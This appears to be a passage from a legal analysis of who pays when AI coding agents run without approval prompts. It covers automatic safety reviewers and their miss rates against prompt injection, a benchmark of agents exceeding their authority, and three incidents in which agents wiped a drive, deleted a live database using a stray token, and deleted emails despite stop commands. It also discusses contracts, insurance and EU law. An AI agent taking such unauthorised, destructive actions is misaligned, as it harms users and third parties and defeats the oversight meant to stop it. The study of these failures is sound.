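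### Letting software decide

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex uses a separate agent to review actions that the user would otherwise have to approve. Codex works freely inside its sandbox. Before it can act outside the sandbox, the reviewer considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely damage. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer route in 4 of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in 3, compared with the 720 times it would have asked under manual approval.

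The reviewer sorts requests by risk. OpenAI says low- and medium-risk actions can run when policy allows, high-risk ones also need sufficient authorisation from the user, and critical ones never run. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run.

Claude Code's classifier works similarly, but it does not enforce a single boundary. It blocks actions such as mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live systems, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. A user can lift many of these blocks by giving permission in the conversation, but the permission must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) is not enough unless the user also names the branch. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary prompts return.

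Permission that a user gives by typing the branch's name would be good evidence for a vendor, because that user knew what was about to happen to the branch, unlike one who clicked through a dialog three months earlier.

Both companies have published error rates. Two of OpenAI's rates are for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a file or web page it reads.

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous cases missed |
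|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic cases of an agent doing too much | 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Prompt injections of three kinds | 0.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | All prompt injections, including destructive deletions | 9.8% |

These tests used different cases, so the table does not show which product is safer. Apollo, an AI safety company, designed its attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, and Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate in ordinary work. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the deletions and similar cases their reviewer missed were not serious, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

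Anthropic also commissioned a comparison from the testing firm Trajectory Labs, using 72 prompt injection scenarios. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review and 19.03% succeeded with Codex in full access. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models even in bypass mode, so the models' own resistance explains most of Anthropic's result. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards, which may have changed its score.

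Evidence from real work is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had already flagged. Serious harm the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and a model graded them. Users also chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

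Automatic reviewers also skip some actions by design. OpenAI's doesn't review what an agent does inside the sandbox, and Anthropic's doesn't check most edits in the project folder. Both companies warn that their systems offer no guarantees. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice can be consistent with its experiment, because checking a single change to a payment system is different from answering the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon.

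Automatic review makes the vendor more responsible for the decision, because its own software approved the command. But treating every dangerous action the reviewer misses as a defect would impose Geistfeld's "perfection tax". Courts can instead compare the reviewer's performance with the published rates. A vendor that says its reviewer catches nine in ten dangerous actions has not promised to catch them all, but it would have trouble explaining a version that caught only five in ten.

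### How often agents exceed their instructions

Approval prompts matter less if agents rarely do anything their users didn't ask for. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how often agents exceed their instructions. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents doing so. Each task specifies the user's request, what counts as completing it, and at least one action the user has not authorised.

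In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and allows it to consult an online forum. In one run, the agent found the fix and completed the task, but it exceeded its authority by using the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

The researchers ran each of the 286 tasks with four models at two levels of reasoning effort, using three different programs to operate them, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). Another model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with it on 97.

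In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). A vendor that defends only against deliberate attacks would miss much of the risk.

The researchers built the tasks from situations where agents had already shown a tendency to overstep, and left the forbidden action technically possible, so the 19.2% rate does not show how often everyday tasks go wrong. They counted only the actions they had defined beforehand, so they may have missed others. Many of the oversteps would not lead to a lawsuit, because 36.6% occurred in tasks where the unauthorised action caused no direct safety or privacy harm.

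Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, program, effort level and subject. This is encouraging for safety confirmations, but the agents chose when to ask, and those that asked may have been more cautious anyway. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised action that an agent proposed. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, so asking real users would probably help less.

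The study affects liability mainly through foreseeability. Since October 2026, a vendor or deployer can hardly claim surprise when an agent does more than its user asked, and someone who turns off every check has even less basis for that claim.

### Is an off switch worth having?

The best argument for letting users turn off approval prompts is that agents sometimes work unattended. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight, when nobody is awake to answer a prompt. If an agent works in a disposable, sandboxed container that holds only copied data, the worst it can do is ruin the copies, so a prompt adds little protection.

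Removing the option to turn off confirmations could also make matters worse. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent prompts drive users towards full access, careless approval or overly broad rules. One rule they found inside OpenAI always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself without a sandbox or prompts. A user who wants fewer interruptions can thus turn off confirmations in a way the vendor never designed, without seeing a warning.

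The argument depends heavily on isolation, however. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends bypass mode for "Isolated containers and VMs only" (a VM, or virtual machine, is a simulated computer). The company's figure of 25% of sessions does not show how many ran in such an environment. The figure is reassuring if most did, but if most ran on ordinary laptops with access to live systems, most of those sessions began in a way that Anthropic advises against, and the company is in a position like Tesla's when drivers used Autosteer on roads that its manual excluded.

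Isolating an agent also leaves some data exposed and takes work to maintain. OpenAI warns that a malicious project can steal anything inside a container, including the user's Codex login details. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because users have to configure each new capability. DeepakNess, a blogger, turned off Antigravity's sandbox because it kept asking him to run the same command.

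User complaints suggest that people find it worse when an agent asks too few questions than when it asks too many. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, found that 4.2% of them involved an agent taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, while 1.2% involved an agent asking unnecessarily. People are more likely to report a lost folder than an annoying prompt, so these figures don't establish how often each problem occurs.

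Automatic review has weakened the case for a complete off switch because, like an off switch, it allows long unattended runs. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because prompts were leading its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. About 10% of its sessions since mid-May had included at least one blocked action, but work continued. OpenAI has gone further with its own staff. The configuration in its *Running Codex safely* turns on Auto-review and permits only sandboxed modes, which rules out the full access that OpenAI offers its customers. A plaintiff's lawyer would show that to a jury. OpenAI could answer that some customers supply their own container, where a second sandbox may not work.

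A vendor could meet that need without offering the switch everywhere. Claude Code already checks for a sandbox before it runs bypass mode with full administrator rights. Anthropic could extend that check to every user of bypass mode and let an administrator approve exceptions for containers that the program fails to recognise. Some developers working alone would find this irritating, and a few would fake the signal it checks for. Those few would then be circumventing a safeguard rather than using a switch the vendor had given them.

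## Files and databases deleted by coding agents: who would pay

Between November 2025 and April 2026, three people published accounts of AI agents that had wiped a drive, a company's database and hundreds of emails. Only one of the three is known to have been using a mode that skipped safety confirmations, and another had told the agent to wait for her approval. A vendor can blame a user for switching off confirmations only if the user actually did so, so it matters which settings each person was using.

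### A drive erased in Turbo mode

Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer in Greece, was using Google's Antigravity to build a program that would sort his pictures by rating. He was not a developer. He needed to restart the program's server, which meant deleting its cache of temporary files, according to Windows Central. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* reports that on 27 November 2025 the agent ran a Windows command, "rmdir /s /q d:\", that deleted everything on his D: drive.

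Tassos was running Antigravity in Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reported that other Reddit users criticised him for this and that he accepted responsibility. The article does not describe how he turned the mode on or what warning he saw, and a court would want to know both.

Nothing confined the agent to the project folder or blocked a command aimed at a whole drive. Windows normally asks for confirmation before this command deletes a folder's contents, but the agent included "/q", which suppresses the question. Tassos had gone without Antigravity's prompts, but the agent removed the Windows prompt.

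Tassos argued on Reddit that "the responsibility is shared" between a user who trusts the tool and a company that builds it without guardrails against obviously dangerous commands. Under American comparative fault rules, a court could divide liability between them. The "sophisticated user" defence would also be weaker against an American hobbyist in his position than against a professional programmer, because Google advertised Antigravity to hobbyists as well as professionals and called it "built for user trust".

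The command bypassed the Recycle Bin, and Tassos's attempts to recover the files largely failed. But he had already backed up most of them on another drive, so he may have lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. Google said it was investigating.

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*), a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of its system. The agent ran into a mismatched login credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

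In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Crane describes how the agent found an API token, a key that lets programs send instructions to Railway, in a file unrelated to its task. The agent used the token to send one deletion request. Nine seconds later, PocketOS's live database and the backups on the same volume were gone.

Crane does not say which of Cursor's approval settings was on. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a commentary on the accident, asserts that the PocketOS team had turned protections off, and says users can do this by pre-approving tools connected through MCP, a standard way of linking agents to other services. But the request Crane published was an ordinary terminal command. Someone could have approved it, pre-approved the program that sent it, or let the agent run everything. Cursor's settings and logs would probably show which, but nobody has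 published them.

PocketOS had written safety rules for the agent. One that Crane quotes barred the agent from running destructive "git commands" unless the user explicitly asked. Git is a tool for tracking changes to code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover deleting a storage volume. Crane has a stronger argument from Cursor's documentation, which advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop commands from damaging live systems. If a court accepts that Cursor was supposed to provide that protection here, the complaint is about a safeguard that failed, not one that a user turned off.

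Railway also lacked a safeguard. According to the company's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion request sent by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to those requests. Rule 407 would generally keep evidence of that later change out of a trial, but not evidence of the delay that the website already had.

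Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane created it to manage web addresses and says Railway gave no warning that it could also delete data. He complains that Railway's tokens cannot be limited to particular operations. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed, including ones tied to a single project, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. That concession would help PocketOS with a failure-to-warn claim against Railway. PocketOS would also have to show that a warning would have changed its behaviour, and Crane's statement that he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do would help with that. Railway could reply that PocketOS left a powerful token in an ordinary file and kept no recent backup elsewhere.

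The deletion hurt people who had no part in these choices. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the drivers who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS has all its data back. The remaining losses are purely financial: staff time, disrupted business and perhaps some lost customers.

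### The inbox that was supposed to wait

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had been testing the open-source agent OpenClaw on a small practice inbox for weeks. In February 2026 she ran it on her real inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to summarize the earlier part of the conversation, and the summary left out her instruction. The agent then started deleting emails. Yue sent three messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to her computer and shut it down. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails. Archived emails still exist, and email services usually keep trashed ones for a while,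 so she may have recovered most of them, but neither account reports whether she did.

Yue had added a safeguard rather than removed one, but only as a sentence in a conversation. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026), in a version dated two days before Yue's post, describes a more reliable safeguard, a setting that requires approval before every terminal command, regardless of what remains in the model's context. The agent deleted the emails through terminal commands, so this setting could have prevented the deletions.

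Yue has not said how she had configured OpenClaw. If she kept the defaults, it may never have enforced approvals for her. An undated copy of OpenClaw's instructions for its command tool states that sandboxing is off by default and that commands then run directly on the user's computer without approval. A later version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* calls running without prompts "the default host behavior", although OpenClaw has since removed that sentence. Under those defaults, a vendor could not argue that Yue switched anything off. It would have to defend a product that made an instruction to wait look effective when the program could not enforce it.

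She called it a "rookie mistake", and a jury might give that remark some weight when dividing the blame, particularly because she works on AI safety. But the agent had handled the practice inbox successfully for weeks, which gave her a reason to trust it, and she had no obvious way to know that a larger inbox would make it lose her instruction.

All three agents later produced statements admitting fault, and Crane called his agent's statement a confession. Such statements are poor evidence of what went wrong. Yue asked her agent if it remembered her instruction, and it answered "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", although by her account the program had lost the instruction before it started deleting. A language model generates such an answer from the text of the conversation, including the accusation in the question. The command log and saved settings are much better evidence.

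### Settings that the user did not choose

A setting that shows confirmations were off does not prove that the user wanted them off. In July 2026 a user complained in the Cursor forum thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode* that the program kept switching out of their chosen mode, in which only pre-approved commands ran without a prompt. The agent had started running other commands without asking, and one of them deleted a database.

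Cursor explained in a reply that its approval prompt included a box, ticked by default, that turned on Auto-review, its version of automatic review. Anyone who clicked "Run" without unticking the box approved the command and also switched future commands to Auto-review. Another reply defended the design on the grounds that Auto-review is safer for people who approve everything without thinking.

That defence has some force, because few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. But this user had picked the stricter mode and, by their own account, watched the commands closely. A click meant to approve one command is weak evidence that the user decided to stop reviewing the rest. The box also may not have caused the deletion, since a participant in the thread could not find the box.

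Software updates can also weaken confirmation settings. In *Latest update reset settings around deletion, Cursor deleted files*, a user reported that an update had replaced "Ask Every Time" with a less strict mode, and that the agent then deleted a file without asking. The user recovered the file from the project's saved history. A vendor can hardly treat a weaker setting as the user's choice if the vendor's own update introduced it. A setting is also not the user's choice if an attacker or the agent itself changed it.

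### What a permission setting authorises

A vendor may argue that a user who actually chose the setting authorised what followed. This argument borrows from agency law, which governs when one person acts on behalf of another. Courts probably won't treat software as a legal person that can agree to act for someone or pay damages. But the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects them to use ideas from agency law to decide whether the person or company that deployed an AI agent authorised its conduct.

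A principal can give actual authority expressly, and the firm counts "settings, or permission toggles" as ways to do so. Authority can also be implied from the task or from past behaviour, such as when a user has repeatedly let the agent do a certain kind of work without stepping in. On this view, a saved setting is evidence of authority, much like a manager's email telling an assistant to go ahead without checking.

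Turning off confirmations lets an agent act without asking, but the task still limits what it may do. Turbo mode gave Antigravity permission to run the commands needed to clear a cache, and nothing in that task called for erasing a drive. The PocketOS agent had a job in the test environment, and even a broad permission to work there would not naturally extend to using a key from an unrelated file to delete live data.

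A vendor can reply that users turn off confirmations because they do not want to specify every step, and so accept the risk of some mistakes. This argument is persuasive when the agent does what the user asked but chooses a clumsy method. If a user tells an agent to free up disk space and it deletes old video files, the instruction arguably covered the deletion. The argument is much less persuasive when the agent performs a task nobody gave it.

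The distinction matters more for contracts and payments than for deleted files. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, recounts that an investor asked an assistant called Instinct to find available dinner reservations. It booked a table instead, and he had to pay a $200 cancellation fee. The restaurant might rely on apparent authority, which protects an outsider who reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the agent may act. It could also argue ratification if the investor had discovered the booking and eaten the dinner, since a principal who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act may be bound by it. People rarely benefit from having their files deleted, so ratification will seldom matter in those cases.

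A business can still face claims from outsiders over acts it did not authorise its agent to perform. A Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A company whose agent wipes a customer's records would likewise fail if it argued that it never authorised the deletion, because the customer can claim that the company was careless in giving the agent access.

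A user also cannot give permission on someone else's behalf. In March 2026 a federal court in California temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet shopping agent from Amazon customers' accounts. The customers had let Comet log in, but the court found that Amazon had not authorized the access and would probably win its claim under computer hacking law. The case is now before the Ninth Circuit. It concerned access, not deletion, but a business that holds customers' records may not be able to consent to a risk on their behalf through its own settings.

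A vendor may sometimes count as its customer's legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screened them for employers, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Someone whose files were deleted would struggle to apply this reasoning to the vendor of a coding tool, because such a vendor has not usually taken over a decision that its customer had a legal duty to make fairly.

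Vogel, who runs the AI governance group EqualAI, thinks the law has not yet settled "what authorization means when the party acting is software". Until it does, contracts will probably decide more of these disputes than agency law.

### What users accept in the terms

Under clause 1.7 of Anysphere's *Terms of Service* for Cursor, a user who enables automatic execution, which runs commands without confirmation, is "assuming all risks associated with the execution of automatically generated code". The clause lists data loss among those risks and makes the user "solely responsible" for the results, including for putting safeguards, testing and monitoring in place. Anysphere accepts "no liability whatsoever" for beta services, which are features still under trial. The current version of the terms is dated 3 September 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, which tracks companies'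 terms. Cursor's website now carries the heading "Cursor is now Grok Build".

The clause is broad, but a user could challenge it. It applies to someone who enables the feature, and Anysphere promises to label the feature clearly. A user whose mode changed through a pre-ticked box could argue that they did not enable the feature and that it was not clearly labelled. Courts generally interpret unclear terms against the company that wrote them, and many states refuse to enforce a term that excuses gross negligence, an extreme lack of care.

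Agent Tunnel's *Terms of Service*, from a much smaller vendor, go further. The program runs commands and changes files "without per-action confirmation prompts", so it has no prompts to switch off. Anyone who uses it accepts the risk of data loss and becomes "solely responsible for maintaining backups and reviewing all AI-generated changes". Making the user responsible for backups is reasonable, because only the user knows which files matter. The duty to review is harder to defend, since without prompts the user can review a deletion only after it has happened.

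Large customers may have different terms. Businesses can sign Cursor's *Master Services Agreement*, for example, so a company that loses data first has to check which contract applied when the loss occurred. In a simulated crisis that EqualAI ran for executives, the fictional company's vendor contracts did not specify who was responsible when an agent made a mistake. Such a business would have to rely on the general law, which is usually worse for someone who has lost only data.

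### One deletion, two victims

Suppose a software firm keeps appointment records for a chain of dental clinics. The firm's managers let its engineers turn off a coding agent's approval prompts. One engineer turns them off and asks the agent to remove old test files. The agent finds a stored password and deletes the live database, which contains the firm's own accounts and the clinics' appointments. The firm loses $200,000 and the clinics lose $300,000, mostly from cancelled appointments. Nobody is physically hurt.

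The firm's contract with the vendor puts the risks of unconfirmed commands on the firm and caps any claim at one year's fees, or $12,000. The firm's contract with the clinics caps their claims against it at $60,000. If the case reached a jury, the jury would assign 70% of the blame to the firm and 30% to the vendor.

The contract is the firm's biggest obstacle to recovering money from the vendor. The vendor would first argue that the firm agreed to bear this exact risk and, if that failed, that the contract caps the vendor's liability at $12,000. The firm could try to overcome these terms by proving gross negligence, for example with records showing that the vendor knew the agent was deleting live databases and did nothing. It could also argue that the vendor had promised a specific protection that did not work, such as a prompt before the agent deletes any live database. A specific promise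 can be enforceable even when the contract disclaims general ones, though the cap may still apply.

In most states, the economic loss rule would probably end the firm's negligence and product liability claims, whatever the court thought of the design.

If the firm got past that rule, it would argue that the agent was a defective product, assuming the court treats software as a product. The removable-guard cases would help the firm get that claim to a jury, though the vendor could answer that the firm was a knowledgeable buyer. As an example of a safer design, the firm could cite Railway's 48-hour delay, which lets an agent work through the night without interrupting anyone and still lets a person undo its worst mistake the next morning.

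A failure-to-warn claim would be weak if the firm's engineers knew the agent could delete live data. It would be stronger if the product had a safeguard whose limits were hard to see. In *Critical incident*, a forum thread about a deleted Documents folder, Cursor explained that its "External-File Protection" limits the agent's editing tools but not terminal commands that delete files. A user could easily assume from the name that files outside the project were safe.

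Comparative fault would reduce any damages the firm won, because it turned off the approvals, left a password where the agent could find it and kept no separate backup. If the firm bore 70% of the blame, it would recover 30% of $200,000, or $60,000, in a state with pure comparative fault. It would recover nothing in a state that bars claimants who bear most of the blame. If the cap covers tort claims, as vendors' caps usually do, the $60,000 would fall to $12,000.

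The clinics have a straightforward claim against the firm for breach of contract if it promised to keep their records safe. They do not need to prove that the agent was defective, and the firm cannot use the vendor's 30% share to reduce a contract claim. But the $60,000 cap would limit the clinics to a fifth of their loss unless they could get it set aside, perhaps by proving gross negligence. Some courts might find gross negligence if the firm gave an unsupervised agent access to the only copy of a customer's records.

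The clinics never accepted the vendor's terms and did nothing careless. But courts in many states would reject their claim against the vendor because they suffered only financial harm and have no contract with it. The preliminary rulings against Snowflake suggest that some courts would let the claim proceed, though those cases involved stolen personal information, which courts may consider a more serious injury than lost appointments.

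| Claim | If the contract terms and the economic loss rule hold | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm against vendor | $0, or up to $12,000 if only the cap applies | $60,000, or $0 in a state that bars claimants with most of the blame |
| Clinics against firm | $60,000 | $300,000 |
| Clinics against vendor | $0 | $90,000 under several liability; up to $300,000 under joint and several liability |

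The clinics cannot collect more than $300,000 in total. In the most likely outcome, they recover $60,000 and bear the other $240,000, although they chose neither the agent nor its settings. If they could sue the vendor under several liability and the firm's cap still applied, they would get $90,000 from the vendor and $60,000 from the firm. The vendor would then pay more than the firm, although its share of the blame is less than half the firm's.

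A vendor that had to pay the full $300,000 would try to recover the firm's $210,000 share, if the firm had the money. The clinics could also sue the company that hosted the database if its system deleted everything immediately, as Railway's did. If a missing appointment record led to a patient's injury, the economic loss rule would no longer protect anyone from the patient's claim.

A customer in the clinics' position can protect itself better before an accident than after one. It can ask for a higher cap on lost data, a separate backup that the supplier's agents cannot reach, and a promise that no agent will work on its records without approvals. Turning the approvals off would then itself be a breach of contract, so the customer would not have to argue about what a careful company would have done.

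### Lawsuits and insurance

No published account of the three incidents reports a lawsuit or settlement. Crane wrote within two days of the deletion that he had contacted lawyers and was documenting everything, but that was before Railway recovered the data. Tassos said he was not trying to criticise Google, and Yue blamed herself. Small losses, recovered data and one-sided terms all discourage people from suing. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects many of the first major disputes over agents to be between businesses and their vendors.

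Insurers will therefore probably pay for some of these losses before any court awards damages, but ordinary business policies are poorly suited to them. The standard American general liability form, written by the Insurance Services Office, covers damage to tangible property but excludes electronic data from that definition, so a firm whose agent erases a customer's database would usually get nothing from that part of the policy. In January 2026 the same organisation introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies. An insurer that uses one might refuse a claim even if an agent caused physical damage, such as the flooded warehouse stock.

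Specialised policies are more likely to pay. A cyber policy often covers the cost of restoring the policyholder's own data, but some policies require a security breach. An agent that the company installed and gave access to is not an intruder, so the company would need a policy that also covers system failures or employees' mistakes. For the clinics' claim, the firm would turn to technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers customers' losses from faulty services. Before selling either policy, the insurer may ask about backups and access controls, and the company can lose its cover if it answers falsely. A firm takes that risk if it promises the insurer human approval for changes to live systems and then lets engineers turn approvals off.

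Insurance cover can also depend on the company reporting an incident promptly, and companies do not always find out quickly. Vogel cites the security firm Manifold's public record of 59 agent incidents since July 2025, in which the median time to discovery was 70 days. A company would notice a missing database at once, but an agent that deletes a few old records every night could go undetected until after the policy has expired.

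An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the policyholder's right to sue whoever caused the loss, a process called subrogation. The insurer gets no better rights than the policyholder had, so the firm's insurer would face the same assumption-of-risk defense and $12,000 cap as the firm if it sued the vendor. The clinics' insurer would face neither, because the clinics never accepted the vendor's terms. It could also fund years of litigation over whether the economic loss rule protects a vendor whose agent deletes a third party's data.

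## The European Union's product liability directive

European consumers will soon avoid several of the obstacles that make American claims over deleted files difficult. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes vendors strictly liable to consumers, but not to businesses, for defective software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. Lost personal files count as damage, and vendors cannot use their terms to exclude the claim.

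Each member state had to bring national laws implementing the directive into force by 9 December 2026. The directive replaces one from 1985, under which it was disputed whether software was a product (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). The new rules cover products that reach the EU market after 8 December. The original text gave the date as 9 December, but a correction moved it by a day (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

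That cut-off is hard to apply to software that changes every week. An agent first sold in 2025 falls under the old rules and probably stays under them after routine updates. But under the directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law, an update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release. If a vendor updates an older agent in 2027 to add a mode for running without safety confirmations, the update might therefore bring the agent under the new law.

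### Which losses count

Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. Article 6 covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property other than the defective product itself, and the destruction or corruption of data, such as files deleted from a hard drive (Recital 20). The vendor has to pay the cost of recovering the files, but someone who can restore everything from a backup at no cost has not necessarily suffered a loss that the directive compensates.

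The directive's rules on work use are stricter for data than for objects. A freelancer can claim for a damaged laptop that she uses for both work and watching films, because the directive excludes property only if it is used exclusively for work. She cannot claim for a lost contact list that mixes clients and friends, because the directive excludes data with any professional use. Legislators chose the stricter rule for data to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

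This would be a problem for someone like Tassos M, the photographer in Greece whose D: drive Antigravity erased. His accident happened too early for the new rules, but even in 2027 a vendor could argue that a photographer's pictures are at least partly for work. PocketOS and the dental clinics would have no claim, because they are businesses that lost business data.

The shop whose stock the sprinklers ruined would also have no claim under the directive, because it used the stock only for business. It would have to rely on a contract or on its country's ordinary law of fault. The directive nearly reverses the position in the United States, where the shop has a strong claim because its property was physically damaged, while a consumer who loses files usually has a weak one.

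### When an agent without confirmations is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public at large may expect, not by what the particular user expected. The test resembles the American consumer-expectations test, and under both it is unclear what anyone expects of an agent whose approval prompts have been switched off. Courts must also consider circumstances such as the product's instructions, the needs of its intended users and its ability to keep learning after sale. Article 7 does not list the cost of a safer design, although it requires courts to take "all circumstances" into account.

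For an off switch, the most important item is the product's reasonably foreseeable use. This includes lawful and readily predictable human behaviour, and even some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. Choosing a documented setting is hardly misuse. Approving the fiftieth prompt without reading it is a lapse of concentration. It is also predictable, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands in the experiment. A vendor would therefore find it hard to defend a design that is safe only when users pay constant attention.

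Under Recital 31, warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. But a product's presentation still affects how much safety people are entitled to expect. If the vendor of a programming tool labels a mode as dangerous and recommends it only for isolated containers, users can expect less safety from it than from the same mode in an app for organising family pictures.

Vendors have two further defences, both narrow for software. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software within its control, and a manufacturer that can still send updates has control. If an update weakened a user's confirmation settings, as one Cursor user reported, the vendor could not escape liability by proving that the product was safe when sold.

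The other defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time. The vendor's own knowledge is irrelevant. Now that Zhang and colleagues have published tests of agents exceeding their instructions, a vendor could rarely claim that this risk was undiscoverable. Covington (2025) reports that Finland's draft law omits the defence.

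### Could changing a setting be a substantial modification?

A vendor might argue that a user who turns off confirmations has made the agent a different product. This is the European counterpart of the defence that protected Reed-Prentice in New York, but the directive's definition makes it hard to apply to a setting that the vendor itself provides.

Article 4 first refers to product safety rules, which may have their own definition of a substantial modification. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, for example, excludes changes that consumers make for their own use. If no such rule applies, a modification is substantial only if it meets two conditions:

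1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee the change.
2. It makes the product more dangerous, or dangerous in a different way.

Turning off confirmations probably meets the second condition but should fail the first, because a vendor that builds an off switch has foreseen that people will use it. A vendor that left the switch out of its risk assessment could try to argue that the change was unforeseen, but the omission would be evidence of a careless design process.

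The vendor's lawyers could point to recital 39, which is looser than Article 4, although a recital cannot override the article it explains. Where product safety rules set no criteria, the recital describes any modification that changes the product's risk profile as substantial.

Even a substantial modification would not make an ordinary user responsible as a manufacturer. Under Article 8, that happens only to someone who modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others or puts it into service commercially. The rule covers a company that rewrites an agent to remove its confirmations and sells the result, but not a parent who changes a setting at home.

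The vendor also has to show that the change was outside its control, and control includes modifications that it "authorises or consents to". A labelled switch in the settings menu looks like authorisation. The best counterargument is recital 18, under which a manufacturer does not consent to someone connecting another product merely by making the connection technically possible. But that recital concerns components, and a vendor that names, documents and supports a mode has done more than make it technically possible.

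If the vendor authorised the change, Article 11 prevents it from arguing that the modification made the product defective only after sale. Raising the argument could therefore leave the vendor worse off. No court has decided the point yet. Circumvention is different, because a user who rewrites the program to defeat a check acts outside the vendor's control and perhaps in a way the vendor did not foresee.

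### Getting evidence from the vendor

A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Under Article 9, however, once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets and keep the request proportionate. Useful records would include earlier reports of the same kind of deletion and data on how quickly users approve prompts. The vendor may have to compile the information into a new document that the court can understand.

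The claimant and the vendor can each request disclosure from the other. The vendor can ask for the transcript and settings on the claimant's computer, which may show who turned off the confirmations and what the agent was told to do.

Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The vendor fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to disclose.
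- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage.

The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. Erasing an entire drive when the user asked to clear a cache may be the software equivalent. Deleting the wrong one of two similarly named folders probably isn't an obvious malfunction, since a careful assistant could make the same mistake.

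If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Under Recital 48, a claimant suing over an AI system does not have to explain how the system works to show that difficulty. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", although it is unclear whether the directive permits this.

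The vendor can rebut all of these presumptions. For example, a court may presume that a missing confirmation caused an unwanted deletion, because that is the typical result. The vendor could respond with evidence that the user had approval fatigue and might have approved the deletion anyway.

### Terms that cannot take the claim away

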